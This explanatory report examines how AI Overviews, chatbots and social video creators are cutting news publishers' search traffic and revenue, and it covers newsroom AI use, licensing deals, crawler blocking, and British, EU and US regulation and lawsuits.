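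Business Insider is one of the best-known cases of job cuts blamed on search. Its organic search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* says this led it to cut 21% of its staff. The fall and the cuts are well documented, but the role of AI is less clear because about two of those three years came before AI Overviews. After AI Overviews launched, though, the site's total audience also shrank. By July 2025 Similarweb estimated that visits were down about 40% in a year, according to Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025).

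In May 2026 Vox Media agreed to sell about half of its business, including New York magazine and its podcasts, to James Murdoch's company Lupa Systems. AdExchanger later reported that Penske Media was buying the rest, which included The Verge and Eater. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Vox Media's chief executive, Jim Bankoff, describes the "decimation of search traffic" as one of several challenges the company had survived. UCLA Anderson Review uses his phrase to explain why Vox Media began selling parts of its business, but Bankoff does not give that reason in the Inquirer.

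Vox Media's sales began before May 2026. It sold Polygon, its video game site, in 2025, and it had made repeated rounds of layoffs since December 2024. Semafor reported that an investment bank had been marketing proposals that pointed to a much broader restructuring or an outright sale. It described Vox Media as the last survivor of a generation of start-ups that investors had funded because of social media and huge traffic numbers. The company was once worth $1 billion, and the New York Times valued the Murdoch deal at more than $300 million, according to Alpert (2026). Murdoch bought only part of the company, so the two figures don't show how much value it has lost or how much of the loss was due to search.

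## What publishers plan to produce and how they use AI

Publishers plan to respond to the loss of search visits by producing more journalism that they think AI can't replace, and less of the general and practical material that used to do well on Google. Search data support cutting back on how-to guides, but provide much less support for cutting back on general news. The data don't yet show whether investigations, the executives' top priority, keep their readers.

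### What the executives want more and less of

Newman asked the executives whether they would put more effort or less into various kinds of content. He reports each result as a net score, the percentage who answered "more" minus the percentage who answered "less". For example, if 12% planned more service journalism (practical advice on subjects such as money, health or cooking), 54% planned less and 34% planned no change, the net score would be 12 − 54 = −42.

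| Kind of content | Net score |
|---|---|
| Original investigations and reporting from the scene | +91 |
| Analysis and explanation | +82 |
| Human stories | +72 |
| Evergreen articles, which stay useful for months or years | −32 |
| General news | −38 |
| Service journalism | −42 |

For investigations to score +91, at least 91% of the executives must have answered "more" and fewer than 5% "less". The −42 for service journalism is consistent with a wider range of answers. Between 42% and 71% could be planning less of it, and up to 29% could be planning more.

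The scores also don't show how much publishers will change their output. A newsroom that adds one investigation a year counts the same as one that hires a team of ten. Few editors would say in a survey that they plan fewer investigations, whatever their budgets. The negative scores are probably a better guide to what will happen, because editors have less reason to exaggerate cuts.

### Does distinctive journalism keep its readers?

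Publishers are making these plans because a chatbot can combine the hundreds of websites that explain how to descale a kettle into an answer that serves the reader as well as any of them. But nobody else has the findings of an investigation until the newspaper publishes them.

Once these stories are published, though, anyone can summarise them. An investigation may take six months, but its main finding often fits in two sentences, and rival sites will repeat it within hours. An AI answer can then draw on the rivals and cite them instead of the newspaper that did the work. Shelby Blackley, who works on search at The Athletic, a sports news site, told CJR that "it feels almost like all control is being taken away", referring to how Google reshapes publishers' content on its own pages. A summary can't easily reproduce the evidence, the pictures or the pleasure of a well-told story, so the strategy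 depends on readers who want more than the main finding.

The search data support the executives' view of articles that mostly answer a question. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers see traffic boost for breaking news from Google Discover*, reports figures from Define Media Group, which manages search work for large American publishers. Search traffic to evergreen articles such as how-tos, explainers and product reviews had fallen 40% since November 2024 at 15 of its biggest national and local brands. Search traffic to breaking news had risen 2%, even though the comparison began in the month of a presidential election.

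Google traffic to breaking news, including traffic from the Discover feed, rose 103%. Nearly all of the growth came from Discover, whose traffic to breaking news rose 168%. If Google News is small enough to ignore, these percentages imply that Discover's share of the brands' Google traffic to breaking news rose from about 60% to about 80%. A publisher that turns to breaking news may therefore gain readers but rely more on a feed that Google can change at any time. Google changed the feed in February 2026, and referrals dipped slightly.

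These figures weaken the case for producing less general news. Breaking news was the only type of content that grew at the 15 brands, and it makes up much of what a general newsroom produces. Executives may have other reasons to cut general news, since readers have no reason to subscribe for a story that every site carries. But AI summaries had not yet taken search traffic from breaking news. In March 2026, MediaPost's *AI Winks At News* quoted Define's explanation that Google's Top Stories row had "so far been protected from AI Overviews incursion". By July, Google was placing the row inside some overviews in Britain, so the protection may not last.

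The British study that Reeves describes also sorted articles by form and subject. From the first quarter of 2025 to the second, Google visits to how-to guides fell by more than 20%. Visits to opinion pieces rose 4% and those to interviews rose 1%, while visits to product reviews fell only 1%. Among narrower categories, the largest rise was 63%, for interviews about the news, and the largest fall was 54%, for food and drink how-to guides.

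Some of these changes must be seasonal. Sport gained 37% and travel 22%. British people look for tax advice in January, when their returns are due, which may help explain a 52% fall for how-tos about business and finance. A single popular interview could also greatly change the figure for a small category.

The size of each category matters more than its growth rate. Ordinary reportage brought in more traffic than all other kinds of article combined, and it lost 4%. Suppose reportage supplies 60% of a site's search visits and opinion 5%. The site would lose 2.4 of every 100 visits from a 4% fall in reportage and regain 0.2 from a 4% rise in opinion, so publishing more columns won't make up the loss.

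Neither study gives a separate figure for investigations. The case for them has to rest on loyalty, reputation and subscriptions rather than on search.

An article's subject can matter as much as its form. According to Press Gazette, the Daily Mail finds that celebrity queries, such as "Ed Sheeran wife", are the most likely to trigger AI Overviews. An article about a singer's marriage may be a human story, the kind of content that scored +72, but a reader who only wants the wife's name can get it from one line of an AI Overview.

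### What service articles paid for

Service journalism can be a cheap source of income for a newsroom whose reporting loses money. A guide that costs $300 to write and earns $25 a month from advertising recovers its cost in a year, and anything it earns later can help pay for a reporter to cover the courts. If its income drops 40% to $15 a month, it takes 20 months to recover its cost. If the income then keeps falling by 40% a year, the guide earns $180 in the first year, $108 in the second and $65 in the third, so it doesn't recover its cost until the third year.

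On these invented figures, new guides are hardly worth commissioning, but old ones still bring in money and cost almost nothing to keep. A steep fall in traffic is therefore a reason to write fewer guides but keep the existing ones. An executive who plans more investigative reporting and less service journalism is giving up some of the income that used to pay for the reporting, and will need to replace it with money from subscribers or elsewhere. Reeves also warns against publishing even more pages in the declining categories to defend the total.

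Large newspapers do not seem to have responded to chatbots by publishing more text so far. In *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, Zhao and Berman (2025) examined 30 newspaper sites and found no sign of such an increase. The number of interactive elements on the sites' pages, however, grew by 68% relative to retail websites. Interactive features such as maps are hard for a chatbot to copy, but the components that serve and target advertisements also grew, by 50%, and those do not make the journalism more distinctive.

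### Where publishers will put their effort

Newman also asked about other companies' platforms:

| Platform or activity | Net score |
|---|---|
| YouTube | +74 |
| AI platforms such as ChatGPT | +61 |
| TikTok | +56 |
| Facebook | −23 |
| Traditional search optimisation | −25 |
| X | −52 |

The executives are following audiences to video, partly by putting their own journalists on camera. A publisher that moves staff from search to YouTube, however, shifts some of its dependence from one Google product to another.

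As many as 37% of the executives could be planning to do more search optimisation despite its score of −25, so the score does not mean that publishers are abandoning it. The +61 for AI platforms is more surprising, since they send news sites so few visits. The executives must be acting on what they expect chatbots to become, or hoping for something other than visits.

Publishers may also be planning more than they have put into practice. In a survey for Digiday's *Dow Jones, Business Insider and other publishers on AI-driven search*, 40% of publishers had not changed their strategy to suit AI search, and another 13% did not know what the terms for such changes meant. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because they asked different people different questions and effort on AI platforms can include negotiating a licensing deal. Even so, some of the publishers that plan to do more may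 be starting from nothing.

### Answer engine optimisation

Answer engine optimisation, also called generative engine optimisation (GEO), means shaping content so that AI systems use and cite it. Chatbots have no public ranking like the one an SEO specialist can check for a given search, so publishers have to write questions that readers might ask, put them to several systems and count how often their own articles appear among the sources.

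Axios focuses on authority, which means getting AI systems to treat its reporters as reliable sources on their subjects, according to Ben Berkowitz, who oversees AI operations in its newsroom. His comments come from Abu-Fadel's summary of *Life after SEO*, a Reuters Institute article from autumn 2026. Berkowitz also thinks Axios's house style of short, labelled paragraphs is "incredibly LLM-friendly". This is his opinion, not a test result, but it is plausible because a system searching for a passage to quote can find one more easily in a short paragraph about a single point.

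Blackley of The Athletic complains that the industry has too little data. Her job title has changed with the field. CJR called her a manager of newsroom SEO in April 2026, and by October she was director of global SEO and AI search. Jessie Willms of the Guardian treats GEO as a layer on top of SEO and wouldn't prioritize it for a site that has not "already done all the basics". Digital Content Next found much the same approach at Hearst Newspapers, Consumer Reports and Forbes.

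A chatbot can cite different sources each time someone asks it the same question. It chooses its words partly at random. Before answering, it may also turn the question into several web searches, and a small change in the search terms brings back different pages. New articles appear between requests, and each company's system uses its own index and rules for choosing sources.

This makes small tests unreliable. Suppose a chatbot cites a newspaper in 30% of its answers to a certain question. An editor who asks the question five times has a one in six chance of never seeing the newspaper at all:

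0.7^5 ≈ 0.17

Even with 100 attempts, the measured rate could easily be anywhere between 21% and 39%, so if an article's citation rate rises from 25% to 35% after an editor rewrites it, the increase may be due to chance.

Larger studies give more stable results, but they don't show editors what to write. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *What AI actually looks at when judging a news publisher*, put 201 questions about publishers to four AI systems and collected 4,003 answers, about five per question from each system. The systems drew on journalism and published standards for questions about trust, and on subscription pages for questions about value for money. In 76% of cases they did not cite the publisher's "About" page. In a separate analysis of four million citations, reported by Tobitt, news publications supplied 14%, with Yahoo, Forbes and Seeking Alpha at the top.

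Journalists who cover one subject in depth may have an advantage in AI answers. Public relations firms have begun to score journalists by how often AI systems cite them, and the scores favour these specialists over famous outlets, according to *AI is changing which journalists matter to PR* (Pachal, 2026). Ezra Eeman of WAN-IFRA, a global association of news publishers, sees a similar opportunity for small outlets that cover local topics few others do. If Pachal and Eeman are right, the original reporting that the executives prefer would also help their outlets get cited in AI answers.

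But a citation brings few visits. Pew found that people clicked a cited source in 1% of overviews. At that rate, if Google cited a newspaper in 100,000 overviews, all the sources together would get roughly 1,000 clicks. If each overview had eight sources and they split the clicks equally, the newspaper would get about 125.

Eeman thinks citations can still help a publisher sell advertising, because it could tell an advertiser "we are in 80% of answers". *Axios publisher says SEO is 'not the answer anymore'* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Nicholas Johnston, the publisher of Axios, wants newsrooms to know how often they appear in AI answers before they negotiate over payment. Axios' *The digital world disruption* (2026) claims that Google has "basically stopped sending people to websites", but the Chartbeat figure it gives as evidence is a fall of 34%. Willms's priorities are better for a publisher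 that needs visits this year, because Google Search still sends far more readers than chatbots do. Johnston's advice suits a company that expects to be paid for its content.

### AI inside the newsroom

Publishers also use AI themselves, mostly where readers won't notice it. In Newman's survey, 97% of the executives rated back-end automation as important, which covers routine jobs such as transcribing interviews, tagging articles by subject and checking copy. OpenAI's *How news organizations are using AI to advance their vital missions* (2026) also lists searchable archives and translations, though OpenAI sells the tools and so has an interest in describing them favourably.

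The results have been modest. While 44% of the executives called their AI projects promising, which suggests the projects had not yet paid off, 42% called the results limited. AI had saved no jobs, according to 67%. It can save time without eliminating jobs. If 30 journalists each save 20 minutes a day on transcription, the newsroom gains ten hours of work, more than one person's full day, but that time is spread across 30 jobs and most editors can fill it with other work.

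Zhao and Berman found that editorial and content roles made up a growing share of newspapers' job advertisements after chatbots arrived. This is weak evidence that the number of these jobs grew, because the share can rise when other vacancies shrink faster, and a vacancy is not necessarily an additional job. It is better evidence that newspapers had not started to replace reporters with software. Job cuts at publishers that have lost search traffic, such as People Inc., suggest that AI may eliminate more jobs by reducing publishers' income than by doing journalists' work.

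### AI-assisted reporters

Newsquest, a large British publisher of local newspapers, uses AI to produce a lot of routine news, the kind most of the executives want to reduce. Maher reports in *Newsquest now employing 36 'AI-assisted reporters'* that the company employs 36 "AI-assisted reporters", up from seven at the end of 2023. They feed press releases into the company's publishing system, which rewrites them as stories. The reporters then check the facts and quotations. LocaliQ, a marketing business that promotes the scheme, says the tool also drafts community updates and stories about planning applications.

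Newsquest presents this as a way to get more original reporting. In its entry for an industry award, AOP's *The AI-Assisted Reporter*, the company says that press releases kept its 600 or so journalists at their desks. The Hexham Courant hired the first AI-assisted reporter in June 2023. According to Maher's *How Newsquest and its seven AI-assisted reporters are using ChatGPT*, the chief executive told an event that when someone felled the famous tree at Sycamore Gap that September, the reporter could more or less fill the paper for a week while a colleague worked on investigations and video.

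The argument makes sense for a local paper, whose readers still expect to hear about roadworks and school fairs. But the evidence is an anecdote and the company's own account. Newsquest would need to show how many more investigations it now publishes, and neither source includes that figure. A chatbot can also very easily replace a rewritten press release, because it can read the same release.

During 2026, some newsrooms went further and let AI write up their own reporters' work. In January, Cleveland.com and its sister newspaper, the Plain Dealer, filled a new post on an "AI rewrite desk". CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) explains that reporters gather the information, a chatbot turns it into an article, and the desk's specialist checks the facts. The editor, Chris Quinn, hopes reporters will spend more time reporting and less time typing.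 This fits the executives' plans better than Newsquest's scheme because the raw material is original, but it gives up the individual voice that Newman expects will be hard for AI to copy.

Human review is the weak point. A person who reviews ten stories in a 7.5-hour day has 45 minutes for each. At 20 stories, that falls to about 22 minutes, and skimming becomes more tempting. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, an August 2026 article based on the experience of 20 media managers, says human oversight is under increasing pressure. At the American newspaper group McClatchy, staff complained to CJR about AI-written summaries and lists that reused their reporting and sometimes got details slightly wrong.

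*AI-assisted news common in NZ* (AUT, 2026) reports that Merja Myllylahti of Auckland University of Technology found that AI tools were common in New Zealand newsrooms and that audiences were probably unaware of when and how journalists used them. Myllylahti warns that incomplete disclosure can erode trust. That would hurt publishers that hope readers will come to them directly because they trust them more than a chatbot.

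## Payment, blocking and legal action over AI use of news

Publishers want Google to list their articles in search without using them to write summaries that replace visits to their sites. Google gave them no straightforward way to choose this until June 2026, when it began testing a new control under pressure from Britain's competition regulator. The regulator has not ordered Google to pay for the articles, and an American judge has dismissed two lawsuits over their use in summaries. Most news executives expect little or no income from AI companies.

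### Which controls separate search from AI answers

AI companies use news articles to train their models and to ground the models' answers. Training teaches a model from a huge collection of text before anyone asks it a question. Grounding means retrieving pages after a user asks a question and basing the answer on them, as AI Overviews do. Grounding threatens visits to news sites more than training does, because it lets a chatbot or an AI Overview answer questions about that morning's news.

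Both stages depend on crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy them. A site can list the crawlers it doesn't want in a text file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore the file, but the large AI companies say they follow it. A newspaper can use it to turn away OpenAI's crawlers without losing its place in Google's search results.

It can't do the same with Google, because a single crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for both the search results and the AI answers. Google's other controls each solve only part of the problem:

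| Control | Effect on Google's AI | Effect on ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot | Google can't collect the pages for its AI features | The site largely disappears |
| Snippet limits | AI Overviews can use less of the text, or none | The preview under the link shrinks or vanishes |
| Google-Extended | Gemini can't train on the pages or use them in answers outside search, but AI Overviews still can | None |
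| Search Console setting, from June 2026 | AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI features in Discover can't use or link to the pages | None, according to Google |

Articles from a publisher that used Google-Extended in 2024 could still appear in AI Overviews, though the publisher might reasonably have thought it had opted out of Google's AI altogether. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (2026) describes publishers as having faced a "stark choice" for about eighteen months between accepting the AI features and losing visibility in search.

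The new setting is in Search Console, Google's free service for site owners. Google includes every site unless its owner opts out, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. Google first offered the setting to a small group of British site owners and said it would extend it worldwide. *Search generative AI controls rolling out beyond the UK*, an article by the marketing agency Herdl, says that some American site owners have since seen it.

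In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google promises that opting out of its AI features will not affect a site's ranking elsewhere in search. It also says that sites that opt out will get no visits from those features.

Suppose 20 newspapers have explained how tariffs work, and an AI Overview cites eight of them. If one of the eight opts out, Google can cite another in its place. Readers get much the same answer, and the newspaper that opted out loses the few clicks its link brought. If all 20 opted out, Google might have to show a worse overview or none, and some readers would click through again. Each newspaper therefore does best if the others opt out and it stays in.

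A publisher with information that nobody else has is in a stronger position, at least until its rivals repeat the story.

### What happened when newspapers blocked AI crawlers

Large newspapers that blocked AI crawlers seem to have lost visits. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2026), a revised version of their 2025 study, Zhao and Berman estimate that weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking.

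About three-quarters of the top publishers blocked these crawlers, starting in mid-2023. Zhao and Berman used archived robots.txt files to date each block, then compared traffic at sites that had blocked with traffic at sites that had not yet done so or never did. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used the same method, difference-in-differences, to measure the effect of overviews on Wikipedia.

The comparison's weak point is that publishers chose when to block. Publishers that expected trouble may have blocked sooner, which would make blocking look more harmful than it was.

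Some traffic services may count visits by bots, so a fall in their figures could mean only that fewer bots visited. To check this, Zhao and Berman also used records of computer use in American households. Human visits fell by about 7% too, but this estimate was imprecise enough that chance could explain it. The estimates for smaller publishers were also negative and imprecise.

The 2025 version of the study estimated much larger losses of 23% of all visits and 14% of human visits. Because a change of method shrank the estimates this much, the finding that visits fell deserves more confidence than the estimates of how much they fell.

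The cause is also unclear. Zhao and Berman think blocked newspapers appeared less often in chatbots' answers, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But models already trained on a newspaper's articles would not lose that information in six weeks, and chatbots sent news sites very few readers at the time. A loss of 7% seems large for either explanation.

The main sample is only 30 newspaper publishers, and the analysis of blocking stops before Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024, so it doesn't show what will happen to sites that use Google's new setting. But it is evidence against the hope that readers will come to a newspaper's site because a chatbot can't read it. Some of the publishers removed their blocks during 2024. A better reason to keep a block is to sell access to the articles, since an AI company has little incentive to pay for what it can take for free.

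### What AI companies pay for

In Newman's survey, 20% of the executives expected significant income from AI companies, 49% expected a minor contribution, 20% expected none and 11% didn't know. According to the Reuters Institute, those who expected significant income worked mainly for upmarket news companies, while most of those who expected none were at local publishers, public broadcasters or companies in smaller countries.

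The split reflects who has been getting the deals. Most of the big ones have gone to upmarket newspapers and news agencies, usually for a licence fee, a fixed sum for the use of their articles over an agreed period. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI, partly as credit for OpenAI's products. In 2025 the Journal reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. That is about 1% of the Times's annual revenue, so even one of the best-known deals is closer to "minor" than "significant".

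Licensing matters more at People Inc., where the 49% rise in the third quarter of 2026 implies licensing revenue of about $52 million, or 18% of its digital revenue. But that includes money from Apple News, which shows readers whole articles, a different business from supplying a chatbot.

A fixed fee gives the publisher a predictable income, and the AI company can use the articles as often as the contract allows. Under a revenue share, the publisher's income depends on how well the AI product sells. Perplexity announced a revenue-share plan in August 2025 with Comet Plus, a $5-a-month subscription. It promised publishers 80% of the revenue and set aside an initial $42.5 million. At full price, each subscriber would bring in $4 a month for all participating publishers to share, so the scheme would need millions of subscribers to replace much advertising income.

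Other schemes charge for each visit by a crawler. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages for millions of sites, began testing "pay per crawl" in July 2025. The site owner sets a price, and Cloudflare refuses any crawler request that doesn't include an agreement to pay, giving the price in its reply. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the owner. At the same time, the company changed its default for new customers so that AI crawlers needed the owner's permission. Previously, they had access unless the owner objected.

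The weakness of this method is that an AI company can fetch an article once and use it many times. Suppose a reader's visit earns a newspaper three cents in advertising, and an AI company pays one cent to crawl an article that then helps answer 100 questions. If only five of the people asking would otherwise have visited the newspaper, the newspaper loses 15 cents and gains one. It would have to charge 15 cents per crawl to break even, and it can't know in advance how often the AI company will use the article.

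Payment for each use avoids this problem. In November 2025, People Inc. announced an agreement under which Microsoft pays each time its Copilot assistant uses the publisher's content. The companies didn't publish the price. In the invented example, a fee of 0.15 cents per answer would cover the loss however popular the article became. But the publisher has to rely on the AI company to count the answers.

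Small publishers rarely have the staff to negotiate these deals, and each has little that an AI company can't find elsewhere. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched in September 2025, is an attempt to solve this. A site publishes its terms in a standard form that crawlers can read, and can ask for payment, credit to the source, or both. A related organisation, the RSL Collective, offers to negotiate for many publishers at once, much as music societies collect royalties for songwriters. Publishers still need AI companies to accept their terms or courts to enforce them.

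Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, has proposed a "Nato for News", in which publishers would bargain together internationally. He thinks they could charge for access, such as a reliable feed of new articles, instead of only for the right to use the text. This seems to suit news better than encyclopedias or recipes, because an AI company needs new articles every day to answer questions about current events.

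Google has started to pay some publishers, though not explicitly for AI Overviews. In December 2025 it announced a pilot programme that pays news organisations, including the Guardian, Der Spiegel and the Washington Post, to take part in tests of AI features such as article summaries on their Google News pages. Google presented the money as part of its existing partnerships, not as an AI licence. Buying a licence from one publisher would make it harder for Google to argue that it owes nothing to others.

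### Britain's rules for Google

Britain has gone furthest in regulating how Google uses publishers' articles. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, a legal label for companies with lasting market power. This lets the CMA set rules for how Google behaves. It imposed the first on 3 June 2026, the day Google announced its new setting.

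The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to do the following:

- let publishers withhold their pages from both training and grounding, inside and outside search;
- give them detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI features;
- take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, with a clear way to reach them;
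- avoid punishing publishers that opt out, for example by ranking them lower.

Most of these rules took effect on 3 December 2026. Google added click data to its AI reports two days earlier. By 3 March 2027 it must also let publishers withhold individual pages from AI answers. A newspaper could then keep out its recipes and explainers but leave in the breaking news it wants cited.

The rules protect publishers anywhere in the world, but only in answers that Google shows to people in the UK. Google doesn't have to remove articles that its models have already been trained on. It may also still use open datasets, collections of text that anyone can download, even if they contain pages whose owners have opted out. Several publishers had asked the CMA to prohibit this.

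The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which explains the decision, sets out both sides' arguments. Some publishers wanted Google to ask permission before using their work. Many also wanted separate choices for training and grounding, or for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google objected that a publisher could then allow grounding, to keep its traffic, while refusing the training that makes the products possible. It called this "free-riding". It also argued that the rules could leave it more restricted than rival AI companies.

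The CMA accepted part of each case. It extended the opt-out to fine-tuning, further training that adapts a model to a particular task, after publishers warned that Google could use it to get round the opt-out. But it refused separate controls for each AI feature, saying too many options would confuse publishers.

The sharpest disagreement was over Googlebot. Several publishers and trade bodies wanted Google to run a separate crawler for AI, which they could block and monitor themselves. The AOP pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI already run separate crawlers. Google called the idea an extreme remedy. The CMA decided that better controls would achieve the same result at lower cost, because a second crawler would have to cover the whole web again and every site would have to serve it. Its decision relies partly on Google's own cost estimates, which some publishers disputed.

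The CMA expects the rules to strengthen publishers in negotiations with Google. This will happen only if Google believes that enough publishers might opt out of AI Overviews, and some respondents to the consultation doubted that publishers could risk doing so, given how prominent AI Overviews have become. In the first year, Google must report every six months how many publishers use the controls. Low use could mean that publishers are content with AI Overviews or that they feel trapped, so the CMA will have to ask them which.

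On 13 July the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, told a House of Lords committee in a letter that the regulator would watch what publishers are paid. If the rules do not produce "a fair exchange of value", it is ready to propose further measures, including work on payment for content.

### The European investigation

The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google has broken competition law, and has not yet reached a decision. According to CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the Commission is concerned that publishers could not keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. It is also examining Google's use of YouTube creators' videos for training. Google said at the time that the case could stifle innovation in a highly competitive market.

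Google can now answer the complaint about opting out by pointing to its new setting. The Commission asked publishers whether the setting was useful, with replies due by 28 August 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, writes that their answers may determine whether the Commission considers it enough. Publishers that want payment have reason to say it isn't, so the Commission will also need traffic figures.

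France has become a test case because Google launched AI Overviews there only on 22 July 2026, more than two years after the United States. Within three weeks, French daily newspapers had complained to the national competition authority. They want the authority to make Google pay for the summaries, according to *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026). Their request follows a July ruling against Meta.

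In late October, five French publisher groups took evidence from the launch to the European Commission. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that the Commission can fine Google up to 10% of its global annual revenue. A fine that large is unlikely, and the money would go to the EU's budget. Publishers would benefit only if the Commission also made Google change its behaviour or if Google offered to pay them to settle the case.

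### The American lawsuits

Publishers have had less success in the United States. On 30 September 2026, federal judge Amit Mehta dismissed antitrust lawsuits by Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Variety and Billboard, and by Chegg, an online education company. The two companies had argued that Google used its power in search to obtain their content for AI products without paying. Mehta wrote that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*).

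The publishers' case depended on their unwritten bargain with Google. According to *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026), Mehta found that this was an "expectation" and not an agreement.

Montti (2026), in *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*, stresses the difference between harm to publishers and the kinds of conduct that federal antitrust law forbids. The ruling does not say that AI Overviews are harmless, and it does not clear Google of being a monopolist. Mehta himself had ruled in 2024 that the company illegally maintained a monopoly in search. To win, the publishers also had to show that Google used this power in a way the law prohibits. Campbell (2026), in *Judge dismisses lawsuits claiming Google's AI Overviews siphon web traffic*, reports that neither lawsuit made a convincing case. Another federal court had dismissed a similar suit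 earlier in the year.

These antitrust decisions do not settle whether copyright law allows AI companies to copy articles. A publisher could lose an antitrust case and still win a copyright case, because a company can infringe copyright without having or abusing market power. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, then licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025. The licence is consistent with the lawsuit, because it is evidence that the articles have a market price.

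## Why publishers name creators as the second threat

A publisher can block an AI company's crawler, charge for access to its articles or sue. It has little defence against a YouTuber who reads its story and explains it to half a million followers, because copyright generally protects an article's wording and not the facts in it. In the survey for the Reuters Institute's trends report, 70% of executives were concerned that creators take time and attention away from publishers' content, and 39% worried about losing their best journalists to the creator business.

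The worry that creators will draw attention away from publishers is well founded for younger audiences and for publishers that sell opinion, but much less so for original reporting, which few creators do. There is also far less evidence that creators take readers from publishers than that AI Overviews do.

### How a creator competes with a newsroom

Social networks used to show people mainly what their friends had posted, so a newspaper's article could spread when friends shared it. Meta said in a court filing that posts from friends and family now account for only 17% of the time people spend on Facebook and 7% on Instagram. Most of the rest goes to videos and other posts by strangers, which the platform's software selects based on each person's interests. A creator with few followers can therefore reach a large audience with a single video. Newman thinks cheerful creators hold people's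 attention in these feeds better than news, which is often depressing.

Creators also need little equipment. Anyone can now make professional-looking video in a bedroom, and AI image and video generators such as Nano Banana and Sora let one person add animation that used to require a studio.

Platforms pay successful creators a share of advertising revenue, and some also offer subscriptions, commissions and licensing deals. Brands also pay creators directly. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, an American trade body, estimated that US spending on creator advertising would reach $37 billion in 2025, growing four times as fast as the industry as a whole. That figure covers all creators, and news creators probably get a small part of it because many brands are nervous about what their advertisements appear beside.

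Readers pay some creators too, mostly for newsletters. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of the public, 21% of Americans who pay for online news pay an individual. About 16% of Americans pay for online news, so roughly 3% of the population pays a creator or independent writer for it.

Creators' biggest advantage is that they can leave the expensive work to someone else. Suppose a newspaper spends $20,000 on an investigation, and a creator spends $300 on a three-minute video about the findings. If each earns $4 per 1,000 views, the creator breaks even at 75,000 views and the newspaper at five million.

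Even 75,000 views is hard to reach in smaller countries, where the top news creators' videos typically get tens of thousands of plays, according to the Reuters Institute's October 2025 study of news creators in 24 countries. Few creators anywhere earn much, and the pressure to keep posting wears many of them out. Those who last often build companies. Hugo Travers, who explains the news to young French people as HugoDécrypte, employs more than 20 people, so he now has some of the costs of a newsroom.

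### Why video feeds send few readers to websites

People who want the full story have to click on a search result, whereas a video feed plays the story itself, with the next video one swipe away. This helps explain why referrals from Facebook and X have fallen.

The Reuters Institute's *From broadcast news to streaming and platforms* (2026) found that 54% of people who get news on TikTok mostly come across it while they are there for other reasons, as do 55% on Instagram. Someone who comes across a news clip this way has little reason to open a newspaper's website. By contrast, 55% of YouTube's news users go there for news on purpose. Among people who watch news videos on YouTube, 23% watch some longer than 20 minutes, while TikTok's news viewers mostly watch clips of under two minutes.

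People report more clicking than this suggests. Of those who use social media for news, 36% say they always or often click through to the original source, compared with 44% for search engines. But the question covers ordinary posts with links as well as video, and people may misremember how often they click.

A publisher that posts on TikTok therefore has to either earn money there, from sponsors or a share of the advertising revenue, or treat its videos as marketing that may never bring in a subscriber.

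### What the public survey shows

The public survey covered 97,520 people in 48 markets, about 2,000 in each. Researchers ran it online in January and February 2026, with age and gender quotas to match each country's population, according to *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026).

In an average week, 77% of respondents watch news video online, and in 45 of the 48 markets more people watch news online than on broadcast television. Only 23% of respondents watch news video on publishers' own sites, down ten percentage points since 2021, while TikTok has gained seven points since 2023 and Instagram five. However, the figures for these platforms don't distinguish between videos by who made them. A BBC report on TikTok counts the same as a creator's monologue, so the growth of video doesn't measure the growth of creators.

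Respondents count as getting news from creators if they came across any in the past week, even in one short clip. The share is 27% for creators who focus on news, and 46% if it includes entertainers and others who only sometimes discuss current affairs.

A second question asked how far creators meet people's news needs. Of the 27%, nearly half (47%) said creators who focus on news met most or all of their needs:

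0.27 × 0.47 ≈ 13% of all respondents

Only 3% of all respondents said creators met all of their needs. This question is hard to interpret, because one video a day may meet all the needs of someone with little interest in news. Such a person might not have read a newspaper anyway.

The share of people who get most or all of their news needs met by creators varies widely by country, from 2% in the Netherlands to 15% in the United States, 19% in Mexico and 26% in Thailand. It reaches 33% in Kenya and 34% in Nigeria, though the samples there overrepresent young, urban English speakers. The Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026) links heavy use of creators to heavy use of social media for news, and finds that strong, trusted news brands have held creators back in much of northern Europe. In Turkey, where the government controls most of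 the national media, many of the best-known creators are journalists who can no longer work freely for mainstream outlets.

Age makes as much difference as country. Almost four in ten people aged 18 to 24 watch news videos on TikTok each week, compared with 12% of those aged 55 and over. YouTube reaches about a third of every age group. In the 24-country study, people who used social media for news said which sources they paid most attention to on one network, chosen at random from those they used. Among under-35s, 48% paid attention to creators and 41% to mainstream media. Among older users, 35% paid attention to creators and 44% to mainstream media. These figures exclude people who get no news from social media, so they overstate how much creators matter to the population as a whole.

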